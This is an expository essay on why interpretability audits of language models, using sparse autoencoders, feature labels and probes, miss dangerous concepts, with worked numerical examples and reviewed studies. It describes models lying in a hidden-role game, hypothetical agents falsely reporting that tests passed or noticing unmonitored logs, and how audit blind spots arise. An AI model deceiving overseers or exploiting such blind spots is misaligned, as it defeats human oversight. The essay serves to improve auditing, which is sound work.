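# How interpretability audits miss dangerous concepts that auditors do not recognise

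## What an interpretability audit looks for and what counts as a miss

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers, and uses the result to produce the next word. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to make sense of the numbers in between. In an interpretability audit, investigators examine these numbers for goals or behaviours that the model's developers did not want. This is one form of alignment auditing, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours by any available means, including talking to the model.

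AI companies already use interpretability to audit their models. Anthropic, for example, experimented with several interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Demand for such methods is also growing, as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to work on methods that directly inspect a model's internal activity.

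Auditors begin an interpretability audit with some idea of what danger looks like, but the concept that would reveal that a model is dangerous may not match that idea. Understanding where they miss the concept requires knowing what they examine.

### Activations, features, labels and probes

Suppose a model reads the sentence "She checked the derivitive twice", in which "derivative" is misspelled. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Real activations are far too long to read at a glance, so suppose the activation at "derivitive" has only three entries, with the invented values (2.0, 0.9, 0.1).

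A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. If mathematics lies along (1, 0, 0) and misspelling along (0, 1, 0), then the activation (2.0, 0.9, 0.1) contains 2.0 units of mathematics and 0.9 units of misspelling, with 0.1 left over that neither feature explains.

In a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns them. It takes an activation h and produces a list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as b + Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and b is a constant offset. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective. Averaged over a large body of text, the network minimises

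‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

The squared term penalises poor rebuilding. Ω(z) penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The full set of learned features is called the dictionary. The objective contains no term for danger or any other human concept. A dangerous concept gets its own feature only if that helps the network rebuild activations accurately while using few features at once.

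Dictionaries typically contain 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which is too many to read by hand. Researchers therefore show a language model some passages that activate a feature and ask it for a short description, called a label. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets a label like "mathematics", and one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets "typos". There are no known correct labels to check these against, so Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature description as a hypothesis about what the feature does. They also warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that a concept is absent, since the concept can be present in an activation while the feature expected for it stays at zero.

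To build a probe, an investigator first picks a concept, such as misspelling, then collects activations from text with and without it and trains a simple classifier to tell the two apart. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to report their own objectives, lists earlier probes for factual falsehoods, lies in role-play, strategic deception, harmful code and backdoors (behaviours that a hidden trigger switches on). Somebody had to think of each of these targets before a probe could be trained for it. A probe also gives only a yes or no answer, so it might indicate that a model has a misaligned objective without giving any clue to what that objective is.

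### From features to a report

In an audit that uses a sparse autoencoder, the auditor extracts features, names them, chooses some to examine, forms and tests a hypothesis, and reports the findings. These steps are unusually clear in AuditBench because a machine carries them out. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one of 14 hidden behaviours into each of the benchmark's 56 models. An investigator agent, which is a language model with a set of tools, then tries to discover the behaviour.

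One of the 14 is a quiet opposition to AI regulation. The agent doesn't know that this is what it is looking for, but it can call a tool that runs 50 generic prompts through the model and extracts the 50 strongest features at each token, with their labels. Another language model scores whether the features at each position share a theme, and the tool discards the positions that score badly, on the assumption that they are noise. This filter is sensible, but it could also discard a strange concept.

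In the case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, the surviving list included "AI governance and oversight", "regulatory frameworks" and "AI safety policy". The agent guessed that the model had unusual opinions about regulation and designed further questions to check. On some versions of this model, the same agent with only ordinary chat never found the behaviour. During the audit, the agent keeps a log of observations and a list of candidate behaviours, which it finally cuts to at most ten. A separate language model, given the right answer, then checks whether any of them matches.

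These conditions are about as favourable as the process gets, because the labels described the danger in plain words, the agent knew there was something to find, and it had ten guesses. Across the whole benchmark, sparse autoencoders helped the agent little.

Audits of real models have no known answer to score against, and they often start from a symptom. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation that started from a very visible symptom. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had replied in Russian to an English prompt. The investigators used a tool that translates activations into ordinary prose, and its output suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into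 English but left the replies in the original language.

### Misses and false alarms

A false negative, or miss, is a dangerous property that the model has and the audit does not report. It counts as a miss whatever the cause. The dictionary may have had no feature for the concept, or an auditor may have examined the right feature and judged it harmless. If an audit correctly reports three dangerous properties but not a fourth, the fourth is still a miss.

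A false alarm is the opposite error, in which an audit reports a danger that does not exist. It wastes time, sometimes a lot of it. Some of the AuditBench tools produced output that suggested misalignment where there was none, and agents could spend their effort on those false leads. But a false alarm appears in the report as a definite claim, so somebody can test it and reject it.

When an audit misses a dangerous concept, its report can be identical to the clean report on a safe model, so rereading it will not reveal the miss. Only a later incident, a different method, or prior knowledge of the model's hidden behaviour can do that. Auditing games rely on prior knowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes them as measuring a tool by how much it helps an auditor uncover a behaviour that researchers have planted. According to the paper, it is unclear whether success on planted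 behaviours carries over to natural ones.

People use clean audit results as evidence that models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, and supports this with four claims. One is that the company's alignment assessment makes such misalignment unlikely. The others concern the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, and how it trained these models. The strength of the claim about the assessment depends on how often the assessment would have come back clean even if such misalignment were present.

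### Three grades of unfamiliarity

"Unfamiliar" covers several different predicaments, and they call for different remedies.

The mildest kind of miss occurs when a danger auditors already look for, such as deception, takes an unexpected form. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 models into a party game in which the model held a secret role and did better by lying about it. All 38 lied at least once. The researchers then examined examples of the lying with GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate in most of the examples, though one labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably.

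DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that no single feature captures this sort of lying. It is also possible that a feature that responds to stories about betrayal doesn't respond when the model itself lies. The evidence is thin, with 2 to 30 games per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call it preliminary. Still, an auditor who had only searched the labels for "deception" would have been reassured.

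An audit can also miss a danger that has an ordinary name but is on nobody's list. Another of the behaviours planted in AuditBench concerns animal welfare. When the investigator agent could only chat with the model, it identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues then also gave the agent summaries of conversations generated by Petri, an automated auditing program whose standard starting instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. The agent now found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, although it could still chat as before. The summaries did help with some other behaviours. The most likely explanation is that the evidence about sabotage drew the agent's attention towards sabotage. The experiment didn't involve the model's internals, but a list of suspicious features could divert an auditor's attention in the same way.

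The hardest case is a concept for which people have no word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that machines form concepts that humans lack, and its best examples come from board games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, and the general idea behind the move, if there was one, remains unexplained. Later researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so a concept can be alien to people and still be learnable.

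Hewitt and colleagues more or less grant that a long enough description will capture any concept, but reply that it may be too cumbersome to use. This reply has some force for audits, because feature labels are short. Hewitt and colleagues also expect models' concepts to diverge from ours once machines outperform people, although one could argue that models will come to share our concepts as they improve. Neither board-game example involves anything dangerous, and a language model trained on human writing may well stay closer to human ideas than a chess program does. The examples suggest that dangerous concepts without names could exist, but not that they are common.

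### The chain of detection

For an audit to catch a danger through a feature, four things have to happen in turn. The concept must be in the dictionary. Someone, or some program, must examine its feature. The examiner must read the feature correctly, and must then recognise that what it stands for is dangerous. As a formula:

P(detected) = P(in dictionary) × P(examined, if in dictionary) × P(read correctly, if examined) × P(danger recognised, if read correctly)

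Suppose, for illustration, that the four steps have probabilities of success of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplying them gives a detection rate of 0.126, so the audit misses about 87% of dangers even though each step succeeds at least half the time. A perfect dictionary would raise detection only to 0.21 if the other figures stayed the same. To reach 90% detection, four equally good steps would each have to succeed about 97% of the time.

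The step at which an audit is most likely to miss a danger depends on how the danger is unfamiliar. The auditor is likely to miss a known danger in an unexpected form at the examination step, because they search for the wrong label. They may miss an unlisted danger there too, or they may follow it through to the last step and then dismiss it as unimportant. A concept without a word is most likely to be missed at the reading step, where the auditor will probably describe it with the nearest familiar word.

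The formula covers only one concept and one route, so it can make an audit look worse than it is. A danger may leave several traces. If there are five, each caught independently with probability 0.126, the chance of catching at least one is about 49%. The chance is probably lower when the same people use the same list to examine all five, because their misses are then unlikely to be independent.

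The "if" in each factor matters because it limits that factor to concepts that passed the earlier steps. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all dangerous concepts are familiar and pass each of the four steps with probability 0.9, while the other half are unfamiliar and pass each step with probability 0.3. The audit catches 66% of the familiar concepts and under 1% of the unfamiliar ones, or 33% overall. By the final step, 96% of the remaining concepts are familiar. The auditors will therefore recognise about 88% of the dangers they have read correctly, but that figure is almost no guide to how they would do with the concepts that dropped out earlier.

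## Extracting features: concepts the dictionary leaves out

An audit that relies on a dictionary of features can miss a dangerous concept because the dictionary has no feature for it. The sparse autoencoder that learns the dictionary has a fixed number of features, and training assigns them to the patterns that most reduce its loss. A pattern that appears on one token in ten million barely affects the loss, so it may not get a feature even if it is the one auditors most need to see.

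### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

Here E has one row of weights per feature, c is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A feature is active on a token when its entry in z is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation with the formula given earlier:

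ĥ = b + Dz

Training adjusts both halves together to minimise a specific version of the earlier objective:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖Dᵢ‖

In this version, the sparsity penalty adds up the strengths of the active features, each multiplied by the length of its direction. The multiplication prevents the network from lowering the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with long directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model. Its largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

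Other designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. In either case, someone must choose the dictionary's size in advance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this chosen size from the number of features the model actually has, which nobody knows.

### Why rare concepts lose

Suppose a dictionary has one slot left and two concepts could fill it. The first appears on 1 token in 1,000, with strength 2. Without a feature for it, the rebuilt activation is off by 2 on each of those tokens, a squared error of 4. Averaged over all tokens, that adds 4/1,000 = 0.004 to the error. The second concept appears on 1 token in 10 million, with strength 10. Leaving it out gives a squared error of 100 on each of those tokens but adds only 0.00001 to the average. The first concept gets the slot because a feature for it reduces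 the average error 400 times as much. The second would need a strength of 200 to match that reduction.

The example ignores the sparsity penalty, but the dictionary would still leave out the rare concept if the penalty were included. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider a simple case in which every concept has strength 1 and concept i appears on a fraction pᵢ of tokens. Leaving the concept out adds 1 to the loss each time it appears, while giving it a feature adds only the penalty λ. A feature for concept i therefore reduces the average loss per token by pᵢ(1 − λ), so a dictionary with N features minimises the loss by representing the N most common concepts. This assumes that concepts don't overlap, which is false of real models, but the prediction fits what researchers have found.

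Templeton and colleagues tested for particular concepts by giving Sonnet a prompt that mentioned the concept and taking the five features that responded most strongly. Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description fitted the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

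They also checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. That left about 12 million working features, which put the threshold slightly below one token in 12 million. If the same rule holds for dictionaries of the typical sizes mentioned earlier, their thresholds are roughly one token in 16,000 to one in 260,000.

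By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Training compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, and Templeton and colleagues suggest that the data needed may grow in proportion to the number of features. If so, going from 12 million working features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

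A concept without its own feature can still appear as a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. A patient auditor might therefore find a dangerous concept through its components, but each component may look harmless. A plan to behave well only when someone is watching could appear as one feature for observation, one for good conduct and one for conditional statements.

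The same dictionaries did contain features for deception, power-seeking and treacherous turns, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. This is presumably partly because people have written a great deal about these dangers. A danger that people seldom discuss is less likely to get a feature, at least if it is also rare inside the model, which it may not be. Templeton and colleagues measured frequency by searching for words, so their rule has not been checked on concepts that have no word. Such a concept may well get a feature if the model uses it constantly, but the feature would then be hard to name.

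Better training methods may also lower the threshold. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a method that did very well on artificial data with known features, scoring about 0.95 out of 1 on F1 for the rarest quarter of them. F1 combines the share of true cases a feature catches with the share of its activations that are correct. But the frequencies came from a sample of 500,000 examples, in which a one-in-ten-million concept would probably not appear. The result is encouraging for moderately rare concepts but doesn't show whether the method would learn very rare ones.

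### What the dictionary fails to explain

The error is the original activation minus the rebuilt one. Researchers often call it dark matter, and it can be large. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

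Some of this error might be noise that auditors can ignore. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by measuring how much of the error a linear formula could predict from the original activation. If the error is largely missing concepts, each with its own direction, then those directions are present in the activation and a linear formula should recover much of the error. They fitted the formulas on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from three open models and tested them on the rest.

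The formulas explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error, depending on the dictionary. Predicting the error itself, including its direction, was harder. For that, they explained 15% to 72% of the variation, or about half overall. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part consists mostly of features the dictionary hasn't learned, together with dense structure that sparse features can't capture. They attribute the unpredictable part mostly to mistakes the sparse autoencoder introduces. This is a hypothesis, though it did well when they tested it on activations with known amounts of added noise.

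The predictable part of the unexplained variance shrinks as dictionaries grow, which is expected if they are learning some of the missing concepts. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stays roughly constant at a given sparsity. A more powerful encoder cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

Engels and colleagues also compared the errors of small and large dictionaries token by token. Multiplying the size of the small dictionary's error on each token by a single constant predicted most of the variation in the larger dictionary's errors, although it did less well when the two were very different in size. Larger dictionaries therefore mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones.

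A wider dictionary will contain some rarer concepts, but if it also gives a clean result, that is much weaker evidence than a clean result from a second audit that misses different concepts. Training another dictionary of the same size may sometimes be more informative, since two training runs on the same model and data can yield different concepts (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). This also means that luck may determine whether a borderline concept appears in any single dictionary.

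A small error doesn't prove that a dictionary is good either. In the example above, leaving out the rare concept changed the average error by 0.00001, too little to notice. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a more drastic failure on artificial data in which some features occur only alongside others. Across 200 training runs, the sparse autoencoders rebuilt the data almost perfectly, yet none recovered the full set of true features. The best match for a typical true feature scored only 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 counted as success. Artificial data may be harder or easier than real activations, but the experiment shows that a sparse autoencoder can rebuild data well from the wrong features.

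### Features with holes in them

Even when a dictionary has a feature for a concept, that feature may fail to activate on some tokens where the concept is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a task with easily checked answers, identifying the first letter of a word. In one dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, they found that a feature that seemed to respond to words starting with S did not activate on "short". The model could still identify the word's first letter, and a simple probe could read it from the activation.

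The information had moved to a different feature, which responded to the word "short" in all its forms. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The "short" feature's direction contained a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the feature activated about five times as strongly, so the component's contribution was about the same. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

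The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to fold a general concept into a more specific feature. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present with strength 1 in the activation for the word "short". A dictionary with one feature for each direction must activate both, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training moves toward the one with the smaller penalty, which leaves the "starts with S" feature off for that word.

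Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the sparse autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside a second, more general one, the autoencoder's version of the general feature failed to activate whenever the specific one was present. They then found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The extra features that let a larger dictionary cover rare concepts can therefore also absorb parts of general ones.

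The holes would matter a great deal for a feature like deception. Suppose it activates on lies in fiction, politics and business, but a more specific feature for software test reports has absorbed the cases in which a model lies about test results. An auditor who watches the deception feature during a coding task would miss those lies. The feature's examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because they only include passages on which it activates. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, describes the pattern as a feature that might activate on 95% of the right tokens but not on an arbitrary 5%. Absorption is one possible reason why features labelled as deception mostly didn't activate when models lied in the party game described earlier.

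Chanin and colleagues consider their measurements an underestimate, since they counted only cases where the main feature was completely inactive and a single other feature had replaced it. But spelling is an unusually neat hierarchy, in which every instance of a word has the same first letter, and it is unknown whether concepts like deception or sabotage are affected as badly. Measuring this would require a reliable probe for the concept, so auditors can't run the check on a danger they haven't thought of.

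Splitting is a related but often milder problem. Templeton and colleagues found that a "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. An auditor can usually recognise that such features belong together. The problem is worse when no feature for the general concept remains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, although the model may use the general category. A general intention to mislead could split in the same way into many narrow habits that would not alarm an auditor.

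The dictionary can also merge two concepts into one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together in the training data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A harmful concept that has only appeared alongside a harmless one would share its feature, and probably its label.

### Concepts that are not single directions

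A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into directions, but a single direction can't fully represent some concepts. The days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Engels and colleagues cite circular features in two families of language models. They also cite "onion-like" features in recurrent neural networks, which don't fit into any smaller linear space.

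A dictionary can use many of its features on a single concept whose values form a circle, leaving fewer for other concepts. Michaud and colleagues trained small sparse autoencoders on points around a circle and found that each additional feature could cover a shorter arc and slightly reduce the loss. Dozens of features could be added before the gains ran out. If a very common concept has this shape, covering it more finely may reduce the loss more than learning a rare concept would. In one simulation, a single such concept took up nearly all the features, and a dictionary of 100 million features captured only 3 million distinct concepts.

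Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, which may be more realistic, the gains from extra features ran out early. The simulation shows only that a dictionary might cover far fewer concepts than its number of features suggests.

Capturing an ordinary concept may also take several features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 categories of images and restaurant reviews. With standard sparse autoencoders, 13 of the 15 needed more than one feature for the best match. But the result depends on the design. For 12 of the 15, the best match across both designs in the study was a single feature from a dictionary that keeps only the strongest few.

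These results bear on an ambitious AI safety plan to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. The plan depends on what researchers sometimes call the strong feature hypothesis, the view that everything a model represents is a direction with a single meaning that people can understand. If that were true, a long enough list would describe the model completely. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, that many concepts are directions of this kind.

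The strong version is much more doubtful, partly because there may be no natural list of simple concepts to find. A model that represents three colours and three shapes separately needs six features, but a dictionary with spare room might learn nine, one for each coloured shape. The longer dictionary would not describe the model any better. Other internal quantities may have no meaning outside the computation they belong to, like a counter that records how many times a program has repeated a step. Researchers who study one feature at a time, by reading the text that activates it, would struggle to interpret a counter.

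A deeper objection is that a system can pursue a goal without representing it. A chess program may choose a move because a long search found better outcomes after it than after the alternatives, yet the program need not contain anything that represents this reason. Bacteria behave in ways that promote their reproduction, with no internal description of that goal. A language model might likewise have habits that together undermine its overseers without having a feature that represents undermining them. It is unclear how much dangerous behaviour could work like this, and elaborate plotting seems likely to leave some explicit trace.

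Some evidence supports the stronger view that all features are directions. Engels and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict the squared length of a whole activation almost perfectly, as one would expect if activations were mostly sums of many separate directions. But they too adopt only the weaker view that some features are directions. The weaker view is enough for an auditor who hopes to find an example of danger, but concluding from a list of features that a model is safe requires the stronger one.

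### Dictionaries for a chosen subject

If dictionaries leave out concepts because they are rare in the training text, one remedy is to change the text. O'Neill and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders only on medical text, about 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance in activations than GemmaScope dictionaries did at the same sparsity. A linear formula could also predict less of the remaining error, which suggests that fewer concepts were missing. The new features included ones for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste. The GemmaScope features that activated on medical text included ones for the word "often", forms of "get", and "a" and "an".

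O'Neill and colleagues also cite a case in which dictionaries trained on general pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while dictionaries trained on chat data did. Auditors studying how a model behaves as an assistant or a tool-using agent should therefore train the dictionary on data from the model doing those jobs.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start from a small sample of text on a subject instead of a whole collection. In one experiment, they took about 9,200 tokens of physics text, used a search model to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar material from a web corpus, and continued training an existing dictionary on the retrieved text. The resulting dictionary had features for a larger share of rare physics terms than one trained further on the full corpus.

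Muhamed and colleagues then tested whether such features are useful. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it relied heavily on gender. They removed the features most responsible for this and tested the classifier on a balanced set. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 76.0% with a general dictionary and 88.5% with one specialised on text similar to five biographies. Most of the advantage disappeared when they retrained the classifier (89.0% against 89.5%). The experiment supports the claim that the specialised dictionary had better features, but because they used labelled data to decide which features to remove, it doesn't test whether an auditor without the labels would have found them.

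All of these methods require somebody to choose the subject, and that choice is already a guess about what the danger is. Auditors who worry about deception will collect deceptive text and get finer features for deception, but with the same number of slots, they may get coarser features for everything else. Muhamed and colleagues list this dependence on the initial sample as a limitation of their method. Auditors can at least choose a broad subject, such as the model's behaviour as a coding agent, which leaves more room for unexpected findings than a narrow one, such as lying about test results.

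Muhamed and colleagues have a second technique that depends less on guessing. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over tokens. They replace the average with a tilted loss,

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(tLᵢ)]

where Lᵢ is the loss on token i, N is the number of tokens in the batch, and a larger t gives more weight to the worst cases. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. The ordinary average is 1.009, and the bad token has a thousandth of the influence on training. With t = 1 the tilted loss is about 3.2, and the bad token has 89% of the influence. Whatever is on that token, the dictionary now has a strong reason to learn it.

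In a very small language model trained on children's stories, the tilted loss reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, it further increased the share of rare terms with features and made the features easier to describe accurately. This looks like the most relevant remedy for unfamiliar dangers, because it prioritises whatever the dictionary reconstructs badly, regardless of subject. But the test that didn't target a particular subject used a dictionary of only 64 features. The tilted loss would also do little to capture a dangerous concept that is both rare and faint, since leaving it out never produces a large loss on any token. Another approach, discussed later under model comparison, is to train a dictionary only on what a reference set of features can't explain.

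Adding features can also make a dictionary seem to capture more concepts than it does. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features from image models with human annotations, and found that even an untrained dictionary matched the annotated concepts better as it grew. With more features to choose from, some will fit by chance. After correcting for chance matches, one design did best on one image model at 512 features and got worse at larger sizes. In one example, none of the four images retrieved for the rare concept of a bird with purple underparts showed such a bird.

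Probes avoid the competition for dictionary slots. An investigator can train one on equal numbers of examples with and without a concept, so the concept's rarity in ordinary text doesn't matter. Probes also tend to be more accurate. In the spelling experiments, no sparse autoencoder feature matched the probes Chanin and colleagues trained for the same letters. A probe is therefore often the better tool for a danger on the auditors' list. But as Muhamed and colleagues observe, methods of this kind depend on curated data that isolates the behaviour, which limits their use on unknown mechanisms. To find dangers that nobody has thought of, auditors still need a method that doesn't start from a list.

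## Naming features: wrong labels and concepts without a word

Each feature in a dictionary starts as a numbered direction without a label. Auditors mostly choose which features to examine by reading their labels, so they can overlook a dangerous concept that the dictionary has captured if its label is dull or wrong. Language models write nearly all of these labels and usually check them too.

### How a feature gets its label

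In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a labelling process whose scores several later studies adopted. They run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature activates. For each feature, they choose 40 passages of 32 tokens, highlight the activating tokens, and ask a language model for a short description of the pattern. A scoring model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature. Writing labels for a million features this way costs about $200.

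Some concepts are hard to label because activations are recorded on a limited sample of text. A concept must appear about once in every 250,000 tokens to supply 40 examples from a sample of 10 million. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet could capture concepts nearly as rare as one token in 12 million, and a sample of this size would contain less than one example of such a concept on average. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B never activated on their sample. This fell to 1% when they used text closer to the model's training data, so better-matched text solves much of this problem.

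The choice of passages also affects the label. A labelling model given only the strongest activations tends to produce a precise description that doesn't fit the weaker ones. Given the whole range, it can produce a description too vague to be useful. Short passages hide patterns that depend on distant text. A feature that activates when a user contradicts something they wrote three pages earlier would look random in windows of 32 tokens.

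A label that fits a feature's strongest examples may not describe the feature as a whole. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that 92% of the labels checked described the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but that such labels did not reliably describe its behaviour on other inputs. Some features activated on both the English and the Russian version of a sentence that didn't contain the labelled concept.

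### What the scores measure

Paulo and colleagues introduced two scores that take little compute and are now common. For the detection score, a model is given a label and a mixture of passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. For the fuzzing score, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model uses the label to predict whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A label that names the right word but the wrong context may do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so using both scores is more informative.

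Fuzzing and detection scores partly track human judgement. When people rated the labels of 81 features, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But a label can score well on both and still omit the fact an auditor most needs.

Suppose a feature activates on the word "passed" when a model claims that software tests passed although it never ran them. The labelling model calls it "statements that software tests passed". In a million passages, 10,000 contain such statements, and the feature activates in 500 of those. A detection test uses 100 of the 500, plus 100 random passages in which the feature is inactive. Only about one of the random passages will say that tests passed, so a scoring model that relies on the label classifies about 199 of the 200 correctly. The label also scores well in fuzzing,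 which tests whether the scoring model can tell if the right words are marked, because the label fits the word "passed". Yet the feature is inactive in 95% of the passages that the label describes, and the label omits the lying.

Random passages are too easy to rule out. A harder comparison would include truthful reports of passing tests, but someone would have to suspect that truthfulness matters before choosing them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that does some of this work by writing 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't, then revising the label when the predictions fail. In one case, it corrected a label about technology and troubleshooting that had missed the main pattern, informal French.

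Across features, one of the revised labels ranked above the original 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model. However, the agent made up to four revisions, and a random ranking of four revisions and one original would put a revision first 80% of the time. The logic of the test therefore supports matched controls better than these figures do.

The scores are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored about 250 features in each of two models, changing one part of the process at a time. When they drew new random examples, the ten features with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Average scores across all features barely moved, so reporting only averages hides the problem. Van der Ben and colleagues consider fuzzing too unreliable to use alone, although it had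 matched human ratings best in the earlier comparison. An auditor who keeps only high-scoring features may therefore be selecting partly at random.

A high score also does not show that the model uses the concept in the label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the labels for these models scored about as well as labels for trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that holding parts of the sparse autoencoder at random values lowered the interpretability score only from 0.90 to 0.87.

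A low score can be equally misleading. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Such a feature is easier to understand if researchers strengthen it and describe how the output changes. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better than others on a score based on this method.

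### Labels for concepts missing from the examples

A labelling model can only describe the passages it receives, so it can mislabel a feature when those passages don't contain the feature's concept. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) split their text into sentences, which removed the line breaks. A dictionary of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B had several features for concepts removed in this way, including one for a new line. The labelling model received unrelated sentences for that feature and described it as "mathematical expressions and significant numerical values".

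The prompt told the labelling model to answer that it found no concept if the sentences had no coherent theme, but the model produced a plausible label anyway. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the examples did include the line breaks, but the labelling model still missed this easily overlooked pattern and gave the label "function definitions in a programming context".

The same could happen with a danger that arises only when a model is working. Suppose a feature activates strongly when an AI agent detects that nobody is reading its logs. Ordinary web text has few examples of this, so the sampled passages that activate the feature most strongly might come from manuals for system administrators. The feature would then get a label like "server logs", and few auditors would examine it further. Labelling features on records of the model's own work would help, for the same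 reason that training the dictionary on those records helps.

FADE also tests labels in more ways than detection and fuzzing do. It measures:

- clarity: whether new text written from the label activates the feature
- responsiveness: whether natural text that contains the concept activates it more strongly than other text
- purity: whether the strongest activations all involve the concept
- faithfulness: whether changing the feature's strength makes the model produce the concept

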